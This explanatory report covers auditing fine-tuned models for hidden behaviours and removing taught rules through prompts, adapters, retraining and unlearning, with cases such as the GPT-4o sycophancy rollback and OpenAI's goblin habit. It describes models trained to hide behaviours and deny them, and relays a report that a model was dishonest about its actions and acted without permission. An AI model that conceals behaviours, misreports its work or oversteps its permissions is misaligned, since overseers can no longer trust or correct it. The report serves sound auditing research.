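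People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. They gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half the versions had learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to admit it. The auditor could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per condition, and a run counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

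| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A second model that writes openings for the assistant's answers | 51.6% |
| A second model that writes messages for the target to continue as the user | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Access to the model's activations helped less than the best of these tools. It raised the auditor's success on some models trained on documents, but lowered it on those with the stronger training against admissions. Extra evidence could also distract the auditor. With the summaries, the auditor questioned the model about a third as often and followed up suspicions they had raised.

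Models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on conversations. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group, trained on documents, to 22.2% for the hardest, trained on conversations. An auditor may therefore find it easier to recover a lesson that a model learned from a handbook than one it learned from sample dialogues. The shop should therefore have a reason to keep its dialogues, which may be the best remaining evidence of what the model learned from them.

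One behaviour shows how hard it can be for an auditor to learn when a model applies what it was taught. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor who didn't claim to work there saw nothing odd. Chat alone rarely exposed the behaviour. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor used this to investigate further. With this tool, the auditor identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models that had been trained less strongly not to admit their behaviour.

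The game is easier than the new owner's problem in that the auditor knows there is something to find and is not penalised for nine wrong guesses. The hidden behaviours were also narrow and deliberately taught, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that more diffuse ones may be harder to detect.

### Training a model to report what it learned

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. With this adapter, the AuditBench auditor succeeded 59% of the time. The next-best tool in their comparison reached 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be small.

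They also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from the game by Marks and colleagues. The replica's outputs described 16 of its 52 trained or tested quirks with the adapter and 2 without it, but never the objective behind them. Similarly, the shop's auditor could learn that the assistant won't give the shop's address or name a customer's nearest tram stop, but not learn what rule the assistant is following.

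These models had deliberately implanted behaviours. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied the side effects of fine-tuning, which are closer to the auditor's fourth question. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B and measured how each had changed the model's response to harmful requests in 13 categories. They then trained introspection adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither.

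On new models and new categories, the best adapter was right 56.3% of the time for Qwen and 51.9% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer from training would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%. Accuracy on new models was higher when the categories were familiar. For Qwen it was 72.6%, compared with 64.6% for always giving the most common answer. Such reports might help an auditor decide what to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

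### Comparing activations before and after training

An auditor who has the model from before training can compare the two versions directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts, took the activations h at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens, and averaged the difference:

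δⱼ = average over texts of (h after trainingⱼ − h before trainingⱼ)

Here j is the token's position. The web texts were unrelated to the training data, so a consistent difference δⱼ reflects something that training added everywhere. To interpret δⱼ, the researchers translated it into the words it most resembled, and they also added a multiple of it to the trained model's activations as the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translation gave words such as "Culinary", and with the difference added, the model began a two-sentence joke as a cake recipe.

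They gave this evidence to an AI auditor based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 narrowly trained models, without the training data. With up to five questions to the models, the auditor identified the broad subject of training in 91% of them. An auditor that could only chat with the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions. The method also detected a love of cats in a model trained only on lists of numbers. In tests on five false facts, the method still worked when the researchers compared the trained model with the original pretrained model instead of the intermediate chat version. That would help the new owner if the previous developer had kept no intermediate copy.

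An auditor can identify the subject of a model's training more easily than what the model was taught about it. The auditor earned a grade of at least 4 out of 5, which required specific details, for only 30% of the models. In the shop example, the comparison might reveal that somebody trained the assistant on customers' addresses, but h₁ and h₂ both concern that subject, so the auditor would still have to test replies on which h₁ and h₂ disagree.

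The traces also depend on narrow training. Minder and colleagues think they arise because every example shares a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Removing the difference from the activations made the trained models worse at predicting their training data, as it should if they are right. When the researchers mixed the training text with an equal amount of unrelated web text, the auditor could at best reliably name the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. If a shop mixes its five hundred refusals with thousands of other dialogues, which is good practice for other reasons, this kind of audit would be much less informative.

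### Why a prompt is a poor preview of training

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program found that putting training examples in a model's prompt was a poor way to predict how fine-tuning on them would affect its answers on other subjects. They fine-tuned a model on each of 100 sets of bad advice, each set on a different subject, such as careers or education. They then asked the fine-tuned models about other subjects and compared the answers with those of the original model, which had examples from the same set in its prompt. A developer who checks for side effects by putting a few of the old chats in a prompt before training on them could therefore miss some.

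They also trained a predictor. It saw the same examples in its prompt, but had learned from half of the sets to answer as the fine-tuned model would. Another model scored every answer for evil from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the typical error as

√(average of (predicted score − actual score)²)

With Qwen3-4B, the predictor had a smaller error than the untrained prompted model and the other baselines, including on sets it hadn't seen. It failed with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. A 14-billion-parameter version also did well at predicting how training on one everyday preference, such as a dream job, affects another, such as ways of handling stress.

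Neither method predicted the result of a stranger case. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model to name places that are now in Poland or Russia by their old German names. The model then answered "Poland" when asked which country suffers most from aggression and "German" when asked which is overly aggressive, which would fit the Second World War. The original model with the examples in its prompt answered Ukraine and Russia, and the trained predictor answered Belgium and Montenegro. In models of up to 14 billion weights, the researchers could not reproduce any generalization that a person would have found truly unpredictable, so the predictor remains untested on the cases where it would be most useful.

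Gemini 3.1 Pro's response to reckless advice in its prompt suggests that emergent misalignment can appear in context, so describing it as appearing only after fine-tuning is too strong. Putting training data in a prompt before fine-tuning can therefore reveal a real problem, but finding none is weak evidence that training will be safe. For instance, fine-tuning on old bird names sometimes changed a model's persona when putting the names in a prompt did not.

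A small trial run is a better preview. The shop could train an adapter on a sample of the old chats, keep the original weights, and give both versions the same requests. Some requests should cover unrelated subjects, and some should borrow wording from the chats in case a behaviour appears only in response to that wording. The trial could still miss effects that need more data or longer training, so the shop should repeat the tests on the final model.

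## Withdrawing or correcting oversight

Suppose the audit shows that the assistant won't tell customers where the shop is. The previous owner ran the business from home and had the assistant taught to keep the shop's address private. The new owner has moved the shop to 3 Station Road and wants people to find it, so the assistant has to unlearn this lesson but keep the rule about customers' addresses.

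### What counts as complete withdrawal

Withdrawal is complete when the model behaves as it would have if nobody had taught it the lesson, even if that behaviour is imperfect. Suppose that without the lesson, the assistant would have refused 3% of requests for the shop's address because it mistook them for questions about somebody's home, and that the lesson raised the refusal rate to 95%. Complete withdrawal returns the rate to 3%. Lowering it to 0% takes a correction, which replaces the old lesson with a new one.

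Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give this definition in mathematical form for lessons taught by training. Let D be all the training data, F the part that taught the lesson, and θ_D the weights after training on everything. An unlearning procedure is exact if

distribution of Unlearn(θ_D, F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

Both sides are distributions because two training runs on the same data can, by chance, end with different weights. An approximate version of the definition allows a small distance between the two sides, in either weights or behaviour.

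The three researchers argue that the field often uses "unlearning" for methods that only stop a model from giving certain answers. A model that refuses every question on a subject seems to have forgotten it, but a model retrained without the data might still answer some of those questions from general knowledge. A model can also keep what it learned from examples after it stops reproducing them. If a developer trained it on mathematical solutions without permission, for example, it might still use the skill it gained to solve other problems. The new owner should therefore ask the assistant more than "What is your address?", because the old lesson may also have made it less likely to give directions from the tram stop.

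### Deleting the prompt

If the lesson c was only in the prompt, deleting it changes the model's output distribution from p_θ(y | c, x) to p_θ(y | x), which is exactly what it would have been if c had never been there. In a new conversation, deleting c therefore removes its effect completely, and the developer doesn't need to know what the model had inferred from it.

Withdrawing an example can take more than deleting it from the prompt. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* that a developer may have used the whole collection to decide which examples go in the prompt. For example, a program might sort the shop's ten thousand marked replies into sixteen groups and pick the most typical reply from each. A reply that never reached the prompt could still have affected the choice, so withdrawing it completely requires choosing again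 without it. The paper's method groups the examples in a way that rarely changes when one is removed, so the computation needed for withdrawal doesn't grow with the size of the collection or the model.

The prompt costs more to run, however, so the break-even point is

answers per withdrawal = (cost of retraining − cost of changing the prompt) / extra cost per answer

If retraining costs $50 and changing the prompt is free, but the prompt adds one cent to each answer, the prompt is cheaper when the shop answers fewer than 5,000 questions between withdrawals. In one of Muresanu and colleagues' tasks, judging statements about sport, a two-example prompt was cheaper than fine-tuning below about 5,200 questions per withdrawal. A shop that rarely changes its rules could easily answer more questions than that between changes, which would make fine-tuning cheaper.

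### What deletion leaves behind

The shop's software may have saved a note such as "Told this customer that our address is private". If the software adds the note to the customer's next chat, the old rule comes back with it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved memory fully, a user has to delete it, the chat where it began, and any copies in the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps.

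A rule's effect is harder to remove from conversations already under way. Suppose the assistant gave the reply y₁ under the old rule and the developer then deletes the rule. For the customer's next message x₂, the model calculates p_θ(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂), in which y₁ still reflects the rule. If y₁ was "I'm afraid I can't share our address", the model may well refuse again because that is consistent with its earlier reply.

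Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that models rely too heavily on their own earlier replies. In one real conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed its earlier reply, the model wrote correct code. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models' final answers stayed equally close to their previous ones whether the conversation so far was good or bad. A user's correction may not stop a mistake from affecting later replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) gives an example in which an assistant wrongly took a prepaid balance to be zero, and the mistake affected a later reply even after the user had corrected it.

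A persona can also persist after its system prompt is removed. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 whose system prompt named it Paul. After a conversation with a person that contained many references to Paul, the agent showed no confusion about its identity in any of 20 tests without the prompt. When the preceding exchange was a single automated status check, it failed all ten tests, for instance by treating Paul as somebody else. These tests used one model and a persona instead of a rule, but they show that the effect of deleting a system prompt mid-conversation can depend heavily on what the conversation contains.

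The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation. If the customer's earlier messages matter, the software could keep them and drop or shorten the assistant's replies. Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, and the answers were often as good as with the full history. But a summary can also preserve the old rule, and dropping every reply loses information. In the prepaid balance example, the assistant without its earlier replies recommended a restart it had already recommended. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) suggests that good replies help models remember easily overlooked constraints by restating them, which is unhelpful once the developer has withdrawn the rule.

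Deleting the rule from the prompt also fails if the shop has already used the assistant's replies for training. Training on refusals written under the old prompt would have unintentionally distilled the rule into the weights.

### Removing a lesson from the weights

| Method | What it restores | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to a checkpoint saved before the lesson | The exact earlier model | Everything taught since |
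| Detach the adapter | The exact model underneath | Everything else the adapter learned |
| Retrain without the lesson | The model that defines complete withdrawal | Time and money |
| Train the behaviour away | The wanted answers in the cases covered | Assurance about other cases |
| Use an unlearning method | At best, something close to retraining | Often some of the model's other abilities |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. If the shop taught the assistant to hide its address in January and to handle refunds in March, going back to December's checkpoint removes both lessons. If the March data still exist, the developer can then retrain that checkpoint on refunds without the January lesson.

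Retraining takes less compute if the developer plans for it. Muresanu and colleagues describe an earlier method that divides the data among n models and combines their answers. To withdraw one example, the developer retrains only the model that saw it, and on average repeats only the second half of that model's training. With ten models, this takes about 5% of the original training compute. But the developer then has to run all ten models to answer each question.

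Adapters make withdrawal easier. LoRA changes a layer's calculation from Wa to (W + BA)a, where a is the layer's input and B and A are small matrices. Training changes only B and A, so detaching them restores Wa exactly. This helps the shop only if the unwanted lesson was trained into its own adapter, because detaching an adapter trained on all the address dialogues would also remove the refusals that protect customers. If the developer trained a second adapter on refunds while the first was attached, the second was trained to work with the first, and detaching the first leaves a combination that nobody has trained or tested.

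The developer could train the behaviour away with dialogues in which the assistant gives the Station Road address. This is quick and may be all the owner needs. But the old refusals could persist in situations that the new dialogues don't cover, much as a cue from the original data could still trigger some misbehaviour after harmless training. The dialogues might also teach the assistant to give out addresses more freely, including customers' addresses.

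Unlearning methods work on the examples that taught the lesson. One common kind, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the set F and continues it on a set R of material to keep. It minimizes

L(θ) = Σ_F log p_θ(y | x) − λ Σ_R log p_θ(y | x)

The first sum falls as the model assigns a lower probability to the old refusals. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards good predictions on the remaining data. The loss doesn't measure how close the model is to the one that retraining would have produced, so a low probability for the refusals doesn't show that withdrawal is complete.

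### Does unlearned material return?

Unlearning by fine-tuning can often be reversed. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested several unlearning methods on models including Yi-6B, mostly to remove scientific abstracts and computer code. After a hundred rounds of gradient ascent at a moderate learning rate, Yi-6B's accuracy on the removed material fell from 78.9% to 9.1%. Brief training on that material raised it to 80.0%. Accuracy on the material the researchers wanted to keep also fell, from 65.5% to 6.2%, and then recovered. With a much higher learning rate, neither recovered, so the unlearning lasted only because it had ruined the model.

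Recovery after training on the removed material is weak evidence that a model had retained it, because a model that had never seen the material would also learn something from it. Stronger evidence is that a tenth of the material was enough to restore performance, and that the models' internal activations had changed little where performance recovered. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that activations stayed almost the same through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged only near the output. These results suggest that the methods mostly changed whether the model expressed what it knew.

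Xu and colleagues did find one case where the removal was more durable. A method that changed only the most influential weights lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the removed material to 27.8%, and subsequent training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%, and the researchers didn't test whether training on the removed material itself would restore it.

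Fine-tuning on harmless data can sometimes restore what a model was trained to forget. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model unlearn facts about ten invented authors, then fine-tuned it on questions that didn't ask for the removed names. Questions that shared the removed questions' sentence structure but were about other authors restored more of the names than different questions about the same ten authors did. Earlier research had attributed such recovery to data about the same subject. Rewording the removed questions in many different ways before unlearning them made the names less likely to return.

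*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes an explanation. Unlearning may make certain answers less likely while leaving much of the structure from earlier fine-tuning intact. Training on harmless data can then strengthen that structure if it affects the same weights in a similar way. The theory covers only knowledge learned through fine-tuning, which includes the shop's lesson.

All of these experiments removed facts or passages of text, so they are only indirect evidence about removing rules. Still, the shop's next round of training might revive the old refusals about its address if the refund dialogues contain many polite refusals with similar phrasing. The developer should therefore repeat the address tests after that training.

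### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI had to withdraw trained behaviour from a widely used product in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

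The prompt change and the rollback therefore started less than a day apart. The new prompt was in use while the rollback was under way, and OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm, though the company gives no measurements. The rollback was fairly quick because the old model still existed, and OpenAI says it took 24 hours because the service had to be kept stable.

If changing a prompt improves a model's behaviour, the fault may still lie in the weights. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of OpenAI's system prompts from before and after the change. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the original system message, but Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase wasn't the cause. OpenAI pointed to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and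 thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

The update had combined several changes, so rolling back to the old weights also undid ones that OpenAI had wanted, including attempts to make better use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI would have lost less by stopping the update before release, when some of its expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. In September 2026 it did cancel a release, that of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission.

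### The goblins

When OpenAI's models began talking about goblins, the company couldn't simply restore an old version. The case later inspired one of the behaviours in the experiments on personas. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. A system prompt told the model to be playful and enthusiastic, and a reward in reinforcement learning encouraged it to fit that description. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

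Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. It rose further with GPT-5.4, when OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblins as the average response under other settings:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning. It describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful habit, the model produces it more often, and developers train on the model's outputs. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of this reuse from direct spread during reinforcement learning, but controlled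 studies have also found that behaviour trained under one prompt can appear under others.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the cause, and its outputs mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4's did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction to the developer prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction as banning talk of goblins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

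With GPT-4o, OpenAI needed the prompt only until it restored the old weights. GPT-5.5 had no equally capable earlier version without the habit, so going back would have meant giving up the new model. The instruction could take effect at once, but it left the habit in the weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. The instruction also doesn't meet the definition of complete withdrawal, because a model that had never received the reward might still mention a pigeon occasionally.

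The new owner could likewise add "Our address is 3 Station Road; give it to anyone who asks" to the system prompt today. That would probably solve most of the problem for customers. But the old refusals might return if someone shortening the prompt later cut the line without knowing why it was there. The developer should record what the line is for, and train the refusals out of the model at the next round of training.

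### Who can withdraw a rule

Being able to delete a line from a prompt easily is an advantage only if the right people delete it for good reasons. A user who restores the goblins in Codex harms nobody, but a user with the same control over the shop's assistant could remove the rule that protects Ana Duarte's address.

Different people can also hold different controls over the same system. OpenAI's memory page lets users control what ChatGPT remembers about them, but a parent can manage the settings of a linked teenager's account, and a company's administrators can restrict the settings at work. Turning memory off doesn't stop limited uses of context for safety in rare, high-risk cases. OpenAI made the decision about the GPT-4o update for everyone, though *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

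Sometimes software drops a rule from the context by accident. Fraile Navarro began studying Paul, an agent with a prompted persona, after it stopped responding as Paul in ordinary use. The software had sent the persona prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In a reconstruction, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the second, while the conversation stayed intact. Of 40 sessions with this fault and at least one automated check, 37 showed a failure, compared with none of 20 in which the software sent the prompt every time.

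The fault could also be hard to notice. After a user's objection, some agents went back to chatting normally, but when asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 still answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the prompt. Restoring the prompt fixed the problem in all ten tests, so the error was easy to reverse once found. But restoring it can't undo the disclosure if the assistant has already given out an address.

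The shop could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve changes to the address rule, keeping every old version, and having its software check that the rule is present before each answer. It could also train the assistant to protect customers' addresses, so that a missing prompt doesn't remove all the protection. Details likely to change, such as the shop's own address and the exception for couriers, are better kept only in the prompt. Training can still wear off, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can undo it, so the owner should restrict access to the weights as well as the prompt.
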